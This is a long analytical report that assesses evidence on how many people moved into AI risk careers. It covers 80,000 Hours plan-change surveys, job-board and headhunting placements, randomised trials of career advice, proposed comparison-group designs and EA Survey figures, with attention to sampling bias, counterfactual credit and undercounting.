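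The 2022 user survey reached a much wider public, but it also went to people who were especially likely to report a change. A summary by 80,000 Hours lists three appeals in the newsletter, two on the podcast, and paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Staff also emailed everyone they had advised, people with earlier changes rated 1 to 10, and people who had told them that 80,000 Hours helped them get a specific job. Team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. This is a sensible way to find successes, but the sample can't be used to estimate how common they are. It probably also exaggerates the share going into AI, because the emails went to all advisees, and advisers already favoured applicants interested in AI.

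Of the people who answered, 1,021 said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff identified 266 criteria-based changes among them. Staff considered 19 of these changes the most impressive examples of counterfactual impact and another 69 moderately impressive. The increase in criteria-based changes from 188 in 2020 to 266 in 2022 is hard to interpret. A coding error in the user survey hid 14 key questions from a significant part of the audience, and staff had to write to those people again.

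In April 2019, 80,000 Hours staff removed an invitation to join the newsletter from the homepage, which cut sign-ups by about 40% for eight months. People whose careers had changed were much more likely to fill out the survey if they subscribed, so 80,000 Hours thought the drop in sign-ups might have made its evaluation worse.

### Flattery, follow-through and shared credit

People who like an organisation may give it too much credit. About a quarter of the people in the 2014 analysis knew the staff personally, and more than 80% called themselves active supporters of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours thought the reports were more likely to overstate its influence than understate it. But it pointed out that many of the new careers were unusual. More than a third of the 107 people were earning to give, for example, which few graduates of elite universities plan to do. It also wrote up ten randomly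 chosen cases and let the people in them correct the accounts. The unusual careers are good evidence that someone in effective altruism influenced these people, but they don't show which organisation was responsible.

A wish to please 80,000 Hours could also have made people more likely to mention AI, though nobody has measured this effect. In an informal poll in early 2020, highly engaged members of the community overestimated how much 80,000 Hours staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. Someone who had that impression and was undecided between AI policy and biosecurity might well have put AI policy on the form.

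Follow-through is easier to check. In 2014, 80,000 Hours found that most people had already acted on their new plans and that few seemed to have abandoned them, although many were still at university. It later published figures for the changes rated 10:

| Progress of people with changes rated 10 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet past a major milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme | 18% | 30% |
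| Past a milestone but still building career capital | 11% | 30% |
| Already having an impact | 72% | 40% |

The share of people already having an impact dropped sharply in 2017 because more people were heading into research, which usually meant graduate school first. Technical AI safety was the main focus that year. As AI became more prominent in the reports, the same number of reports meant fewer people already at work. Of the 50 changes rated 10 in 2017, about 20 were by people already having an impact, across all fields.

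Several groups can also claim credit for the same career change. The 2018 appendix imagines one group spending 49 hours helping someone change career and another spending one hour. The person changes career once, but if they needed both groups, each can claim the whole change and the claims add up to two. If either group alone would have been enough, neither can claim any of the change and the total is zero.

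This kind of overlap is common. In 2022, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans, and 61% had heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours. In 2018, 80,000 Hours said it reduced its estimates to allow for what would have happened anyway, by anywhere from less than 20% to more than 80%. It admitted it couldn't be confident about any single case but thought the examples were convincing as a group. Cotra's interviews in 2019 suggest that those reductions were too small on average.

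### What the reports say about AI

80,000 Hours has published several breakdowns of plan changes by destination, but no two of them cover the same kind of group:

| Group | People | AI | Largest other destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of changes up to 2013 | 20 | Not listed; 3 towards reducing existential risk | 12 towards earning to give, 6 towards EA organisations |
| Rated 10, 2015–2016 | 32 | 3, plus 1 studying machine learning | 16 at EA organisations, 8 donors |
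| Random sample rated 1, 2016 | 30 | Not listed; 2 starting PhDs in economics or machine learning | 7 pledges, 5 in policy |
| Random sample rated 0.1, 2016 | 30 | None listed | 10 in corporate jobs, 5 earning to give |
| Survey answers, late 2016 | 415 | 26% planned to work on AI risk | 37% economic empowerment and 36% health in poor countries |
| Rated 10, 2017 | 50 | The largest group | 9 at EA organisations, 4 earning to give |
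| Rated 100, up to 2018 | 20 | Included in catastrophic risks | All in catastrophic risks or "meta" work |

The 26% is the only figure for AI from a large group, but it is easy to misread because people could choose several causes. The percentages for all the answers add up to 253%, so the average person chose about two and a half, and AI received about a tenth of all the choices. Someone who ticked AI, climate change and health in poor countries could work on only one of them at a time, and the survey doesn't show which one.

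80,000 Hours tried to correct for this by looking at people who said they now intended to work on a different problem. Of these, 15% chose only from AI risk, biosecurity, global priorities research and promoting effective altruism. It concluded that roughly 15% of all plan changes were moves into its top areas. But only about 28% of plan changes involved a different problem, so the share would be about 4% (15% of 28%). That figure is rough too, because the 28% is weighted by impact and comes from a slightly different set of respondents.

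Most of these people were not active effective altruists either. In the 2016 survey, 68% of people with a plan change liked the ideas of effective altruism but were not yet actively involved, and 26% were actively or heavily involved. People who planned to work on AI may have been more involved than average, but without a breakdown of involvement by career plan, there is no way to tell how many of them to count as effective altruists.

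AI's rise among the changes rated 10 is the strongest sign of a real shift. AI accounted for three or four people out of 32 in 2015 and 2016, and was the largest group among 50 in 2017. More than half of the new technical safety cases were people in their early to mid-twenties who had studied a quantitative subject and knew of effective altruism but were not active in it. By the end of 2017, more than 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours. One had published a paper on the subject and three more were writing one.

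But 80,000 Hours had also been looking for people who might move into AI. In 2017 it replaced workshops with one-to-one coaching and chose applicants partly for their chances of entering its "priority paths", several of which were in AI. Its article on AI risk ended with an invitation to get help, which brought in one or two excellent candidates a month. The following year, AI safety researchers told staff that applicants should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. 80,000 Hours raised its standard, though not quite that far, and reported that fewer people changed their plans towards technical AI research as a result. The rise and later fall in reported changes therefore depended partly on whom 80,000 Hours encouraged.

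A move into AI can affect the figures differently from one person to the next. Four of the seven people described in the 2018 review and its appendix had moved towards AI. Cullen, a law student already interested in effective altruism, was considering environmental law, prison law, or corporate law to earn money to donate. An adviser suggested AI policy and made some introductions. After an internship, Cullen received a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which adds one to the number of effective altruists moving into AI.

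Michael Page, a former lawyer, worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and OpenAI before joining CSET, a think tank focused on AI policy. Page estimated that the switch to direct work came two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours. A change like this adds one person to the count in the earlier year and removes one from the count two years later, so it makes little difference to the total over a decade. Zac Kenton gave up plans for a career in theoretical physics after reading the career guide, worked as a data scientist, and then became a machine learning researcher at Oxford. Carina Prunkl, a philosopher of physics, learned about AI governance from the website and gained a deeper understanding of effective altruism from an adviser. Kenton and Prunkl both became more involved in effective altruism while moving into AI, so a count limited to existing members would leave them out.

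### Why weighting raises AI's share

The points can't correct for any of this, because AI work tends to earn more of them. The 2018 guide to the ratings gives AI strategy research as an example of a 100 and graduate study aimed at AI safety as an example of a 10. A Giving What We Can pledge was worth 1. The AI share of points is

$$S = \frac{\sum_r r\,a_r}{\sum_r r\,(a_r + b_r)}$$

where *a* is the number of AI changes with rating *r* and *b* is the number of other changes with that rating. If both groups have the same average rating, *S* equals the share of people who moved into AI. If AI changes have a higher average, *S* is larger. In this invented example, 20 people move into AI and 80 into other work:

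| How staff rate the changes | AI points | Other points | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rated 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Half of AI changes and a tenth of the others rated 10, the rest rated 1 | 110 | 152 | 42% |
| The same, after one AI change goes from 10 to 100 | 200 | 152 | 57% |

The share almost triples even though the same 100 people do the same things in every row. This weighting makes sense for 80,000 Hours' own purpose. If its staff are right that an extra person does far more good in AI safety than elsewhere, a measure of impact should give that person more weight. But a rising AI share of points may only mean that staff have come to value AI work more highly.

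The 80,000 Hours advising team did not have a count of career changes by cause in 2023. Someone asked on the EA Forum that September how often advisers directed people away from AI safety. Hoskin replied in *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* that they were certainly more likely to point people towards it than away from it, but had no good statistics on which causes people favoured when they applied, discussed on the call, or ended up pursuing. Another user wanted percentages to refute the joke that advisers "just tell everyone to go into AI safety". Hoskin didn't think the team tracked what share of people it believed should go into the field.

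In the 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents put AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems, ahead of climate change (49%) and global poverty and health (47%). The difference between this figure and the 26% from 2016 doesn't show that interest in AI more than doubled. The 2016 question was about which problems people planned to work on, and only people with a plan change answered it, whereas the 2022 question was about opinions and went to everyone who took the survey.

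Plan changes also became less prominent in what 80,000 Hours published. The summary of the *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023) starts with growth in audience engagement, such as a doubling of podcast listening time in two years. The next review runs to mid-2025 and gives no total for plan changes. Its appendix lists five stories added to the website since 2023, about Allan Saldanha, Ethan Perez, Katie Hearsum, Neel Nanda and Rashida Polk. Perez and Nanda are AI safety researchers, and Hearsum chairs the board of 80,000 Hours' own charity. Because staff choose which stories to publish, the proportion of AI safety researchers among these five doesn't show how many of the people they influence go into AI.

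## Recorded job placements and tests against a comparison group

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. It also knew of 24 placements since 2023 in which its headhunters had made a difference. A placement is firmer evidence than a plan change, because the person has started something. But these counts miss many people, and the job-board figures don't show how many placements were in AI. They also can't show what the same people would have done without help. Measuring that requires a comparison group, which Animal Advocacy Careers used in randomised trials of two similar services.

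### People who found work through the job board

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported job placements for 142 people in 2024 and another 40 in 2025. The 2025 count covers only part of the year, and staff often hear about placements late, so the lower number isn't evidence that hiring collapsed. 80,000 Hours thought the recorded numbers could be too low by a factor of up to three, which would put the true number for 2024 as high as 426.

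If staff hear about a constant fraction of the people who find work through the board each year, the undercount would distort the trend only slightly. But if that fraction rises from one third to two thirds because staff ask more people, the number of recorded placements doubles even though the same number of people get jobs.

The board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024 and had one known placement for every 39 of them, or one for every 13 if the true number of placements was three times higher. It had one known placement for about every 6,800 clicks. The much smaller board run by Animal Advocacy Careers seems to do better, with one for every 1,750 clicks. The organisation's *Program 1 achievements* (2022) reports about 14,000 clicks in nine months and eight people known to have found roles in a year and a half. With only eight people and periods that don't match, the difference may just mean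 that a small organisation hears from more of its users.

The 142 include people who found volunteer projects or grants instead of jobs, and a later update also counts fellowships, contract work and scholarships. 80,000 Hours was particularly excited about two programmes, the Horizon Fellowship and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. A MATS scholar may well go on to a career in AI safety, but has not yet started a lasting job in it. If the scholar finds one through the board the following year, the totals for the two years will count that person's single move into AI twice.

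80,000 Hours breaks down the placements from 2018 to 2024 by employer. That is less helpful for measuring moves into AI than a breakdown by cause, because many employers work on several problems. One entry includes jobs at Effective Ventures Operations, whose staff supported a whole group of projects. The same difficulty arises with the ten employers that 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* names as places where its advisees work:

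| Main field | Employers named on the advising page |
|---|---|
| AI | Google DeepMind, AI Safety Institute, Center for AI Safety, Anthropic |
| One other field | Good Food Institute, GiveWell, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Several fields | US government, Open Philanthropy, RAND |

Between four and seven of the ten organisations employ advisees in AI, depending on what advisees do at the last three. The list is promotional and gives no headcounts, so it can't replace a breakdown of placements. For example, GiveWell might employ one former advisee and Anthropic thirty, or the other way round.

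The board's other figures allow a very rough guess at how many of the 142 went into AI. If placements followed the mix of vacancies, about 23% of which concerned AI in 2024, 33 people did. If they followed the interests of users, 88% of whom have clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant jobs since the 2025 change of focus, 125 did. Tripling both numbers to allow for the undercount gives 98 and 375. The true number could still fall outside this range, and some of the people are not effective altruists.

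### Asking the employers

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that a survey of 91 organisations about the job board had found around 181 placements that its usual tracking had missed. That is about as many as the 182 it had already recorded for 2024 and the first part of 2025. Some of the 181 may date from earlier years, but the finding still supports the warning about an undercount. Because the survey added so many missed placements, a jump in the total afterwards would be poor evidence of a jump in hiring.

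Employers know whom they hired and when, but they are less reliable on how the person found the job. An applicant may see the same vacancy on the 80,000 Hours board, on LinkedIn and in a friend's message, then name whichever comes to mind on the application form.

In the same survey, 45 organisations gave usable answers about the quality of candidates, and applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of their top candidates. This is a high share for one website, but these were only half of the organisations surveyed. Employers who recruit often through the board have more reason to answer and are more likely to record where applicants come from. If the other 46 had as many top candidates on average but found none of them through the board, the overall share would be 10.3%.

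It is also unclear whether the 20.8% is an average of the employers' percentages or a percentage of all their top candidates, and the two can differ. Suppose one employer has 10 top candidates, five of them from the board, and another has 90, nine of them from the board. The average of the two employers' percentages is 30%, but only 14% of the candidates came from the board.

A top candidate may also not be hired. An organisation with one vacancy and five top candidates will reject four of them, and the same applicant may be a top candidate at several organisations. The employers reported more low-quality applicants from the board than in 2024, though their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. More people were evidently applying, which fits the growth in clicks, but the extra applicants were less likely to be hired.

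### What the headhunters achieved

The headhunting figure is smaller but more directly about AI, because the service looks for candidates for organisations working on AI safety and governance, including biosecurity and support roles that help with this work. 80,000 Hours paused the service in 2021, partly because early data suggested it was less cost-effective than advising. Between the restart in 2023 and the September 2025 review, the team carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had some counterfactual effect, about one for every 20 searches.

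The rate is probably too low, since 264 of the 491 searches took place in 2025 and some of those employers would still have been interviewing. The team's lists also grew from an average of 14 names per search in 2023 to 31 in 2024, which gave employers more choice but didn't create more posts.

80,000 Hours judged that in 15 cases in 2025, someone took a role that probably wouldn't otherwise have been filled. Its evidence was that the employer had not been considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. Both facts are fairly easy to check with the employer, so this is a better test than asking people years later how much a website influenced them.

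But the two facts show only that this employer would probably not have hired this person, which is a narrower conclusion than the one 80,000 Hours drew. The employer might still have filled the post with the second-best candidate. The facts also don't show whether the person was new to AI risk work or had only moved from one AI safety group to another.

In August 2026, De Santis said the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. If those placements meet the same standard as the 15 cases, the team recorded at least 26 more in about a year. The standard may be looser, since "helped place" doesn't require that the employer would otherwise have missed the candidate.

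Earlier stages of the process produce much bigger numbers. In the last quarter of 2025, the headhunters counted 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and had not previously known about. By the summer of 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, hiring managers had contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times in a single quarter, or about 11 times per search. Using these contacts to measure talent flow would greatly overstate it, because the service covers only the first stage of hiring, in which the employer invites people to apply or suggest somebody else, and most of those invited will not get a job. A few hires may also go unrecorded when a candidate passes the invitation to a friend.

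| Placement figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 2024 | People known to have found any opportunity on the job board |
| 40 | 2025, up to the review | The same |
| About 181 | Not dated | Further job-board placements, learned of through the employer survey |
| 24 | 2023 to the September 2025 review | Headhunting placements with some counterfactual effect |
| More than 40 | 2025 to August 2026 | People the headhunters helped to place |

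The rows overlap in time and use different standards, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total.

### Placements compared with plan changes

Unlike a job placement, which has an employer and a starting date, a plan change can rest entirely on what someone says about the future. Caleb W, who appears in 80,000 Hours' notes to its 2018 review, counted as a plan change although nobody had placed him in a job. He was a policy adviser in New Zealand who already wanted to reduce existential risk. After getting advice on his options abroad, he started a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University. He put the chance that he would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours at under 50%.

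Habiba Islam attended the first 80,000 Hours lecture in 2011, then became a barrister and a consultant. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours independently encouraged her to apply for an administrative post shared by two Oxford research institutes, and she got it. Her case would make a solid placement record, but it would be dated 2018, seven years after the lecture, and would include only the last of several influences. It would also be hard to classify by cause, because one institute worked on AI among other risks and the other on global priorities.

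The most common way 80,000 Hours influences careers may not produce a recorded placement. 80,000 Hours wrote in the same notes that people typically read its material for several years before gradually becoming convinced that they should change direction. If such a reader then hears about a job from a friend, the headhunters and the people running the job board will have no reason to record the move. Similarly, a podcast listener who leaves banking for AI policy after fifty episodes appears in the placement figures only if they also use one of the other services.

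A placement total could fall even as 80,000 Hours moved more people into AI, if its videos and articles led to more of the moves. The total could also rise without any extra moves, if people who would have found the same jobs through friends began to use the job board.

Careers organisations sometimes count transitions that never take place. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change career, estimated that it supported more than 50 high-impact career transitions in 2025. In the same report, it removed a small number of previously counted transitions because they "did not ultimately materialise". The small number is reassuring, but rechecking the people already on a list can't identify anyone who was wrongly left off it.

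Animal Advocacy Careers also tried to estimate how much of each placement it had caused. Its staff interviewed the people who had found roles and asked how they had searched, whether they had heard about the role elsewhere, and what they would have done otherwise. The staff expressed the results in "importance- and counterfactuals-adjusted placements", or ICAPs. One ICAP is roughly the value of a top candidate appearing from nowhere and taking an average job at an effective animal charity.

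| Service, 2021 to mid-2022 | Known placements | ICAPs | ICAPs per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job board | 8 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Recruitment | 4 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

One woman in the job-board group was already using the 80,000 Hours board, LinkedIn and two other sites, and was compiling her own list of animal charities to approach. She didn't think she had seen the role anywhere else. But someone searching that hard might well have found a different job in the same movement, so hers should count as less than one full placement.

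If the same discount applied to 80,000 Hours, its 142 placements would be worth about 48. That is only an illustration, because the discount comes from eight people in another field and reflects the importance of the job as well as what would have happened anyway. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers*, a review from late 2023, praised the ICAP as innovative. It also recommended confidence intervals and a detailed rubric for judging counterfactuals, so that two interviewers would be more likely to score the same case alike. (Charity Entrepreneurship had helped to found Animal Advocacy Careers, so it was not a wholly independent judge.)

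Interviews of this kind still rely on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise, and Ajeya Cotra's check on the 2018 plan changes showed that such guesses can overstate 80,000 Hours' influence.

### Two randomised trials of career advice

A randomised trial avoids the need to guess what would have happened without the service. The organisers offer the service to a random half of the applicants and later compare them with the other half, the control group. Because chance alone decides who gets the offer, the two groups should on average be equally ambitious, well qualified and interested in the cause.

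Animal Advocacy Careers ran two such trials and registered its plans in advance. One tested a call of about an hour, similar in style to those at 80,000 Hours. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks on animal advocacy, effective altruism and career planning. Applicants in the control groups received an email apologising that the organisation could not provide the service.

| | Advising call | Online course |
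|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Took it up | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10% |
| Finished | | 42 completed all of it |

Six months after people applied, a survey measured their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they now expected to do. Animal Advocacy Careers compared everyone it had offered a service with everyone in the control group, excluding people who had not given valid answers. This was the right choice because people who finish a nine-week course are unusually motivated, so comparing only them with the control group would have undone the balance that randomisation created.

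People offered a call were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had found a new role that could help them do more for animals. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to have changed which charities they supported with money or time. Their expected impact was higher by an average of a quarter of a step on the scale, where one step is, for instance, the difference between "no change" and "somewhat higher".

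The course seemed to affect plans more than actions. About 20 percentage points more people reported at least a small change in their long-term career plans, and 14 points more had changed which job they intended to apply for next. Neither service had a noticeable effect on attitudes. The staff had predicted better results but were still impressed and decided to offer both services again.

They called the evidence tentative, and it is weaker than the list of effects suggests. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The small samples explain much of this. Suppose 20% of the control group and 30% of those offered a call would find a suitable new role within six months. With 67 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. An 80%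 chance of detecting such an effect would require about 290 people in each group.

The other main problem was that many people, especially in the control group, never answered the second survey, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. David Reinstein, who had given the organisation feedback on the studies, argued in the comments that these dropouts made it hard to be confident of any effect. He recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed in characteristics that the services could not have influenced, which suggests that people had not dropped out at random.

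Differences in reporting could make the service appear to help even if it made no difference. Suppose 20 out of 100 people in each group find a new role. Those who had a call are glad to report it, while those in the control group have less reason to.

| | Offered a call | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Found a role, and answered | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Didn't find a role, and answered | 52 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
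| Share with a new role, among those who answered | 26% | 17% |

The survey would show a gap of nine percentage points, close to the "one in ten" in the real trial.

Reinstein mentioned a statistical method for putting limits on this error. In the example, 70 people answered in the group that had a call and 60 in the control group. An analyst removes ten people from the larger group to make the response rates equal. Removing ten who found roles makes the service look as bad as possible and leaves 8 of 60 with roles, or 13%. Removing ten who didn't makes it look as good as possible and leaves 18 of 60, or 30%. Compared with 17% in the control group, the effect is between minus 3 and plus 13 percentage points. The method assumes that anyone who would answer without a call would also answer after one. The limits include the true effect of zero, but also a large benefit, and Reinstein warned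 that they tend to be very wide when many people drop out.

Staff also used LinkedIn to compare the jobs that participants appeared to hold when they applied with those they held 7.5 to 13 months later. This method didn't depend on people answering a survey, and it gave them no reason to flatter the organisation. The results looked promising, but staff judged the jobs subjectively and followed people for less time than many career changes take. Reinstein wanted a longer follow-up in which whoever rated the jobs didn't know which group each person was in.

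Trials of job-search help can avoid these difficulties. In *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues randomly gave some participants in a South African job-readiness programme four hours of training in using LinkedIn, and found a lasting rise in employment. They surveyed people again after six and twelve months, and about the same share of the trained and untrained groups failed to answer. But it is much easier to measure whether someone has a job than whether they have moved into one that does more good.

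The results of the animal advocacy trials don't apply directly to AI. An experienced fundraiser can join an animal charity within six months, while someone who wants to do technical AI safety research may first need several years of study. Animal Advocacy Careers also included applicants without selecting the most promising. It later estimated that such unfiltered calls were about half as cost-effective as its course, for the same amount of staff time. 80,000 Hours advises only a small minority of its applicants. Its advice might help these people much more, or they might have succeeded without it.

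Animal Advocacy Careers also reported that about 7% of participants in the first three rounds of the course started a new paid job in effective animal advocacy within six months of signing up. Without a control group for comparison, this figure is very limited evidence of the course's effect, as the organisation acknowledged, because people who sign up are often already looking for such a job.

The control groups, however, reduced the number of applicants who received the services. In its plans for 2021, Animal Advocacy Careers said it was slightly disappointed with the number of participants in most of its services and would not assign half of the applicants to a control group again.

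### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

80,000 Hours could run a test against a comparison group without turning away more applicants, because it already turns most of them away. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls, so roughly 8,100 applicants didn't have one.

Simply comparing accepted and rejected applicants would be badly misleading. In 2018 the advisers gave priority to "tier 1" applicants, roughly the top 20%, whom they chose partly for their chances of entering a priority career path. If 30% of accepted applicants later worked on AI risk and 5% of rejected ones did, much of the gap could exist because the advisers chose people who were already likely to do that work.

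People close to the borderline make a fairer comparison. If advisers give each application a score and accept everyone above a certain mark, the applicants just above the mark should closely resemble those just below it. A difference in their later careers would then be good evidence that the calls mattered. Some accepted people never book a call, and a few rejected ones may get one anyway, so the analyst divides the difference in careers by the difference in calls:

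$$\text{effect of a call} = \frac{Y_{\text{above}} - Y_{\text{below}}}{C_{\text{above}} - C_{\text{below}}}$$

Here *Y* is the share of each group that starts AI risk work within, say, two years, and *C* is the share that had a call. Suppose there are 300 people on each side of the mark. Of those above it, 80% have a call and 15% start AI risk work. Of those below it, 5% have a call and 10% start AI risk work. The effect of a call is the 5-point difference in *Y* divided by the 0.75 difference in *C*, or about 6.7 points.

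Even with 600 people, the 5-point difference could be due to chance, because its margin of error would be slightly more than 5 points either way. Four years of applications would give a clearer answer. 80,000 Hours received just over 25,000 applications between 2021 and 2024, and comparing 1,200 people on each side would halve the margin.

The review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports neither a comparison of this kind nor a randomised trial. For advising, it gives the number of calls and an average usefulness rating, which was 6.03 out of 7 in 2024 and had barely changed since 2020. A high rating shows that people were pleased with their calls, but they could be just as pleased if a call confirmed what they already planned to do. 80,000 Hours staff knew about the animal advocacy trials, and Brenton Mayer, its interim chief executive in 2023, had commented on a draft of the results.

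The comparison could easily go wrong. Advisers may judge applications as a whole instead of scoring them, which would leave no clear cutoff. If they do use scores, they may raise those of borderline applicants who seem especially keen. People just above the cutoff would then be keener than those just below it, which would bias the comparison. The cutoff also changed in 2025, by different amounts for different applicants, so an analyst would need a separate cutoff for each period and for applicants with different interests. The analyst would also have to exclude calls that advisers offer to people who never applied.

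80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI* says that its advisers now focus on people who can make a big difference soon, which often means those with at least five years of work experience. Results for the students and recent graduates advised in earlier years might not hold for these more experienced people.

Rejected applicants can still read the website, use the job board or ask another careers service, and 80,000 Hours now offers an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying. The better these alternatives are, the smaller the measured effect of a call will be, even if advice in general is very useful. Rejection may also discourage some people from trying to enter AI safety, which would widen the gap between the two groups and make the call seem more helpful than it was.

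Borderline applicants may also be the wrong people to study. 80,000 Hours has long believed that a few exceptional cases account for most of its impact, and the strongest applicants are far above the cutoff. A test of borderline applicants could correctly show that calls do little for them but miss a large effect on the strongest applicants.

A lottery would solve some of these problems. The advisers could accept their strongest 1,000 applicants as usual, then choose 300 of the next 600 at random. They would hold the same number of calls as before, and they could not favour anyone among those 600. They would still have to find out what happened to both groups, preferably from public career records, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey. The comparison would still exclude the strongest applicants, since all of them would be accepted.

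Neither method accounts for competition for jobs. Suppose employers have 40 AI safety posts, and without any advice 20 would go to the comparison group and 20 to the group that gets calls. The calls make people better at applying, so the group that gets them fills 25 of the posts and the comparison group fills 15. The comparison shows a gap of ten people in favour of the calls, although 40 people start AI safety work either way.

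## Surveys of effective altruists and counts of people working on AI risk

The most direct figure for the share of effective altruists who work on AI dates from 2019, when AI made up about 18% of the causes that the most engaged members said they were working on. More recent counts of people at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, but they include people outside the movement, so they don't measure how many effective altruists have joined the field.

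### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities can't draw a random sample of effective altruists because nobody has a list of them. Instead, anyone who hears about the EA Survey can fill it out, and 2,078 people did in 2024. Direct emails brought in 29.4% of them, 80,000 Hours 18.5%, and the blog Astral Codex Ten 14.6%. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer, but can't tell how much less likely.

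How people reach the survey affects the results. When Rethink Priorities excluded everyone who reached it through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. If 80,000 Hours promoted the survey more heavily one year, the organization would appear more important.

The sample has also shrunk. The number of people who answered the question about gender fell 41%, from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more people. For example, the share whose main career strategy was earning to give rose from 10.2% to 15%. But if as many people answered the careers question as the one about gender, the number of respondents earning to give fell from about 331 to 287.

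Some respondents leave an email address or log in, so Rethink Priorities can match their answers from one survey to the next. Its staff did this when a forum user asked whether left-wing members had quit the movement. Their figures imply that they matched about 730 of the roughly 3,200 people who answered in 2022. The same method could measure talent flow if both surveys asked which cause people worked in. Suppose 60 of the 730 worked on AI in 2022 and 90 did in 2024. Newcomers to the survey could not have caused that rise, because the same people answered both times. The method would still miss the 77% who were not matched, who may have left the movement, ignored the survey or used a different email address.

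### What effective altruists do for a living

In 2024, 56.7% of respondents had full-time jobs, 11.4% worked part time, 11.7% were self-employed and 23.3% were students, with some in more than one group. Since 2020, the share with full-time jobs had risen from 48.6%, and the share of undergraduates had fallen from 17.7% to 9.4%. The average respondent was 32, five years older than in 2014. An older sample will probably contain more people with AI jobs, even if each generation makes the same career choices as the one before.

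The most common career strategy was research, at 18.5%, followed by earning to give. Another 14% of respondents were still deciding. None of these answers identifies a cause, since a researcher may study AI, malaria or chicken welfare.

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for their main approach to doing good. The most common answer was full-time work on an impactful cause (28.7%), followed by giving money (26.5%) and building skills for later (26%). Another 8.6% worked part time on such a cause. In total, 37.3% worked on a cause of some kind, which is a rough ceiling on the share working on AI risk. If a fifth of them worked on AI risk, that would be about 7% of respondents, and if half did, about 19%.

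Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4% worked full time on an impactful cause, compared with 11.7% of the rest. A survey with a higher proportion of less engaged respondents would therefore find a smaller share working on AI risk, unless those respondents were unusually interested in AI.

For the cause people work in, the better source is the 2019 survey. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* took the answers of people who rated their engagement at 5 out of 5 and set them beside its estimates of funding. The categories for people and money don't match exactly, but these four are close:

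| Cause | Share of work reported by the most engaged, 2019 | Share of EA funding, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 13% |
| Global poverty and health | 6% | 44% |
| Biosecurity | 4% | 10% |

AI was the largest category of work, though movement building was close behind with 15%. Far fewer people worked in global health than its share of the movement's spending would suggest.

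The 18% is a share of answers, because people could choose several causes and 80,000 Hours scaled the total to 100%. If the average person chose one and a half causes, 27% of people chose AI. In the full sample, which includes less engaged members, AI risk came second. According to Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey, the most common answer was improving rationality, decision making and science.

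Some of these people probably did not have AI risk jobs. A commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, the forum version of the 80,000 Hours article, pointed out that the figure for mental health probably included ordinary psychologists, but thought this was less of a problem for causes more distinctive of effective altruism. That view was reasonable for AI in 2019, but the problem would be much bigger now, because a respondent who builds customer-service chatbots might also tick "AI".

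In the same survey, 1,206 people named a field in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Of these, 103 chose machine learning and only 13 chose technical AI safety. Most of the people who said they worked on AI in 2019 must have been new to it, working on policy or support, or doing something other than AI safety.

80,000 Hours scaled the 18% up to an estimate of 430 people. It later clarified that the base for this estimate, about 2,300 highly engaged effective altruists, included everyone who rated their engagement 4 or 5, not just those who answered 5. Because the two groups gave very similar answers about causes, 430 is still a fair estimate for the larger group, but it is too high for the most engaged alone. Even for the larger group, it is hard to reconcile with an independent estimate that the whole AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022,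 three years later. The independent estimate may have missed people, and the survey count probably included students, part-timers and people in ordinary AI jobs.

The 2019 survey also shows that many more respondents wanted jobs at EA organisations than had them. At the time, 207 respondents worked at an EA organisation. Another 607 had applied for such a job or planned a career in one, but had never worked at an EA organisation. Among people asked what kept them from getting more involved, 29% said there were too few job openings that suited them.

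Data on effective altruists' opinions is easier to find than data on their jobs. In 2024, survey respondents rated AI risks and global health about equally, and roughly 70% gave each a top or near-top rating. AI was a top priority for 35%, nearly as many as the 37% who worked on any impactful cause, so many of those who prioritized AI can't have been working on it. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, so the rise of AI is a real change of opinion among respondents, but it isn't evidence that they changed jobs at the same rate.

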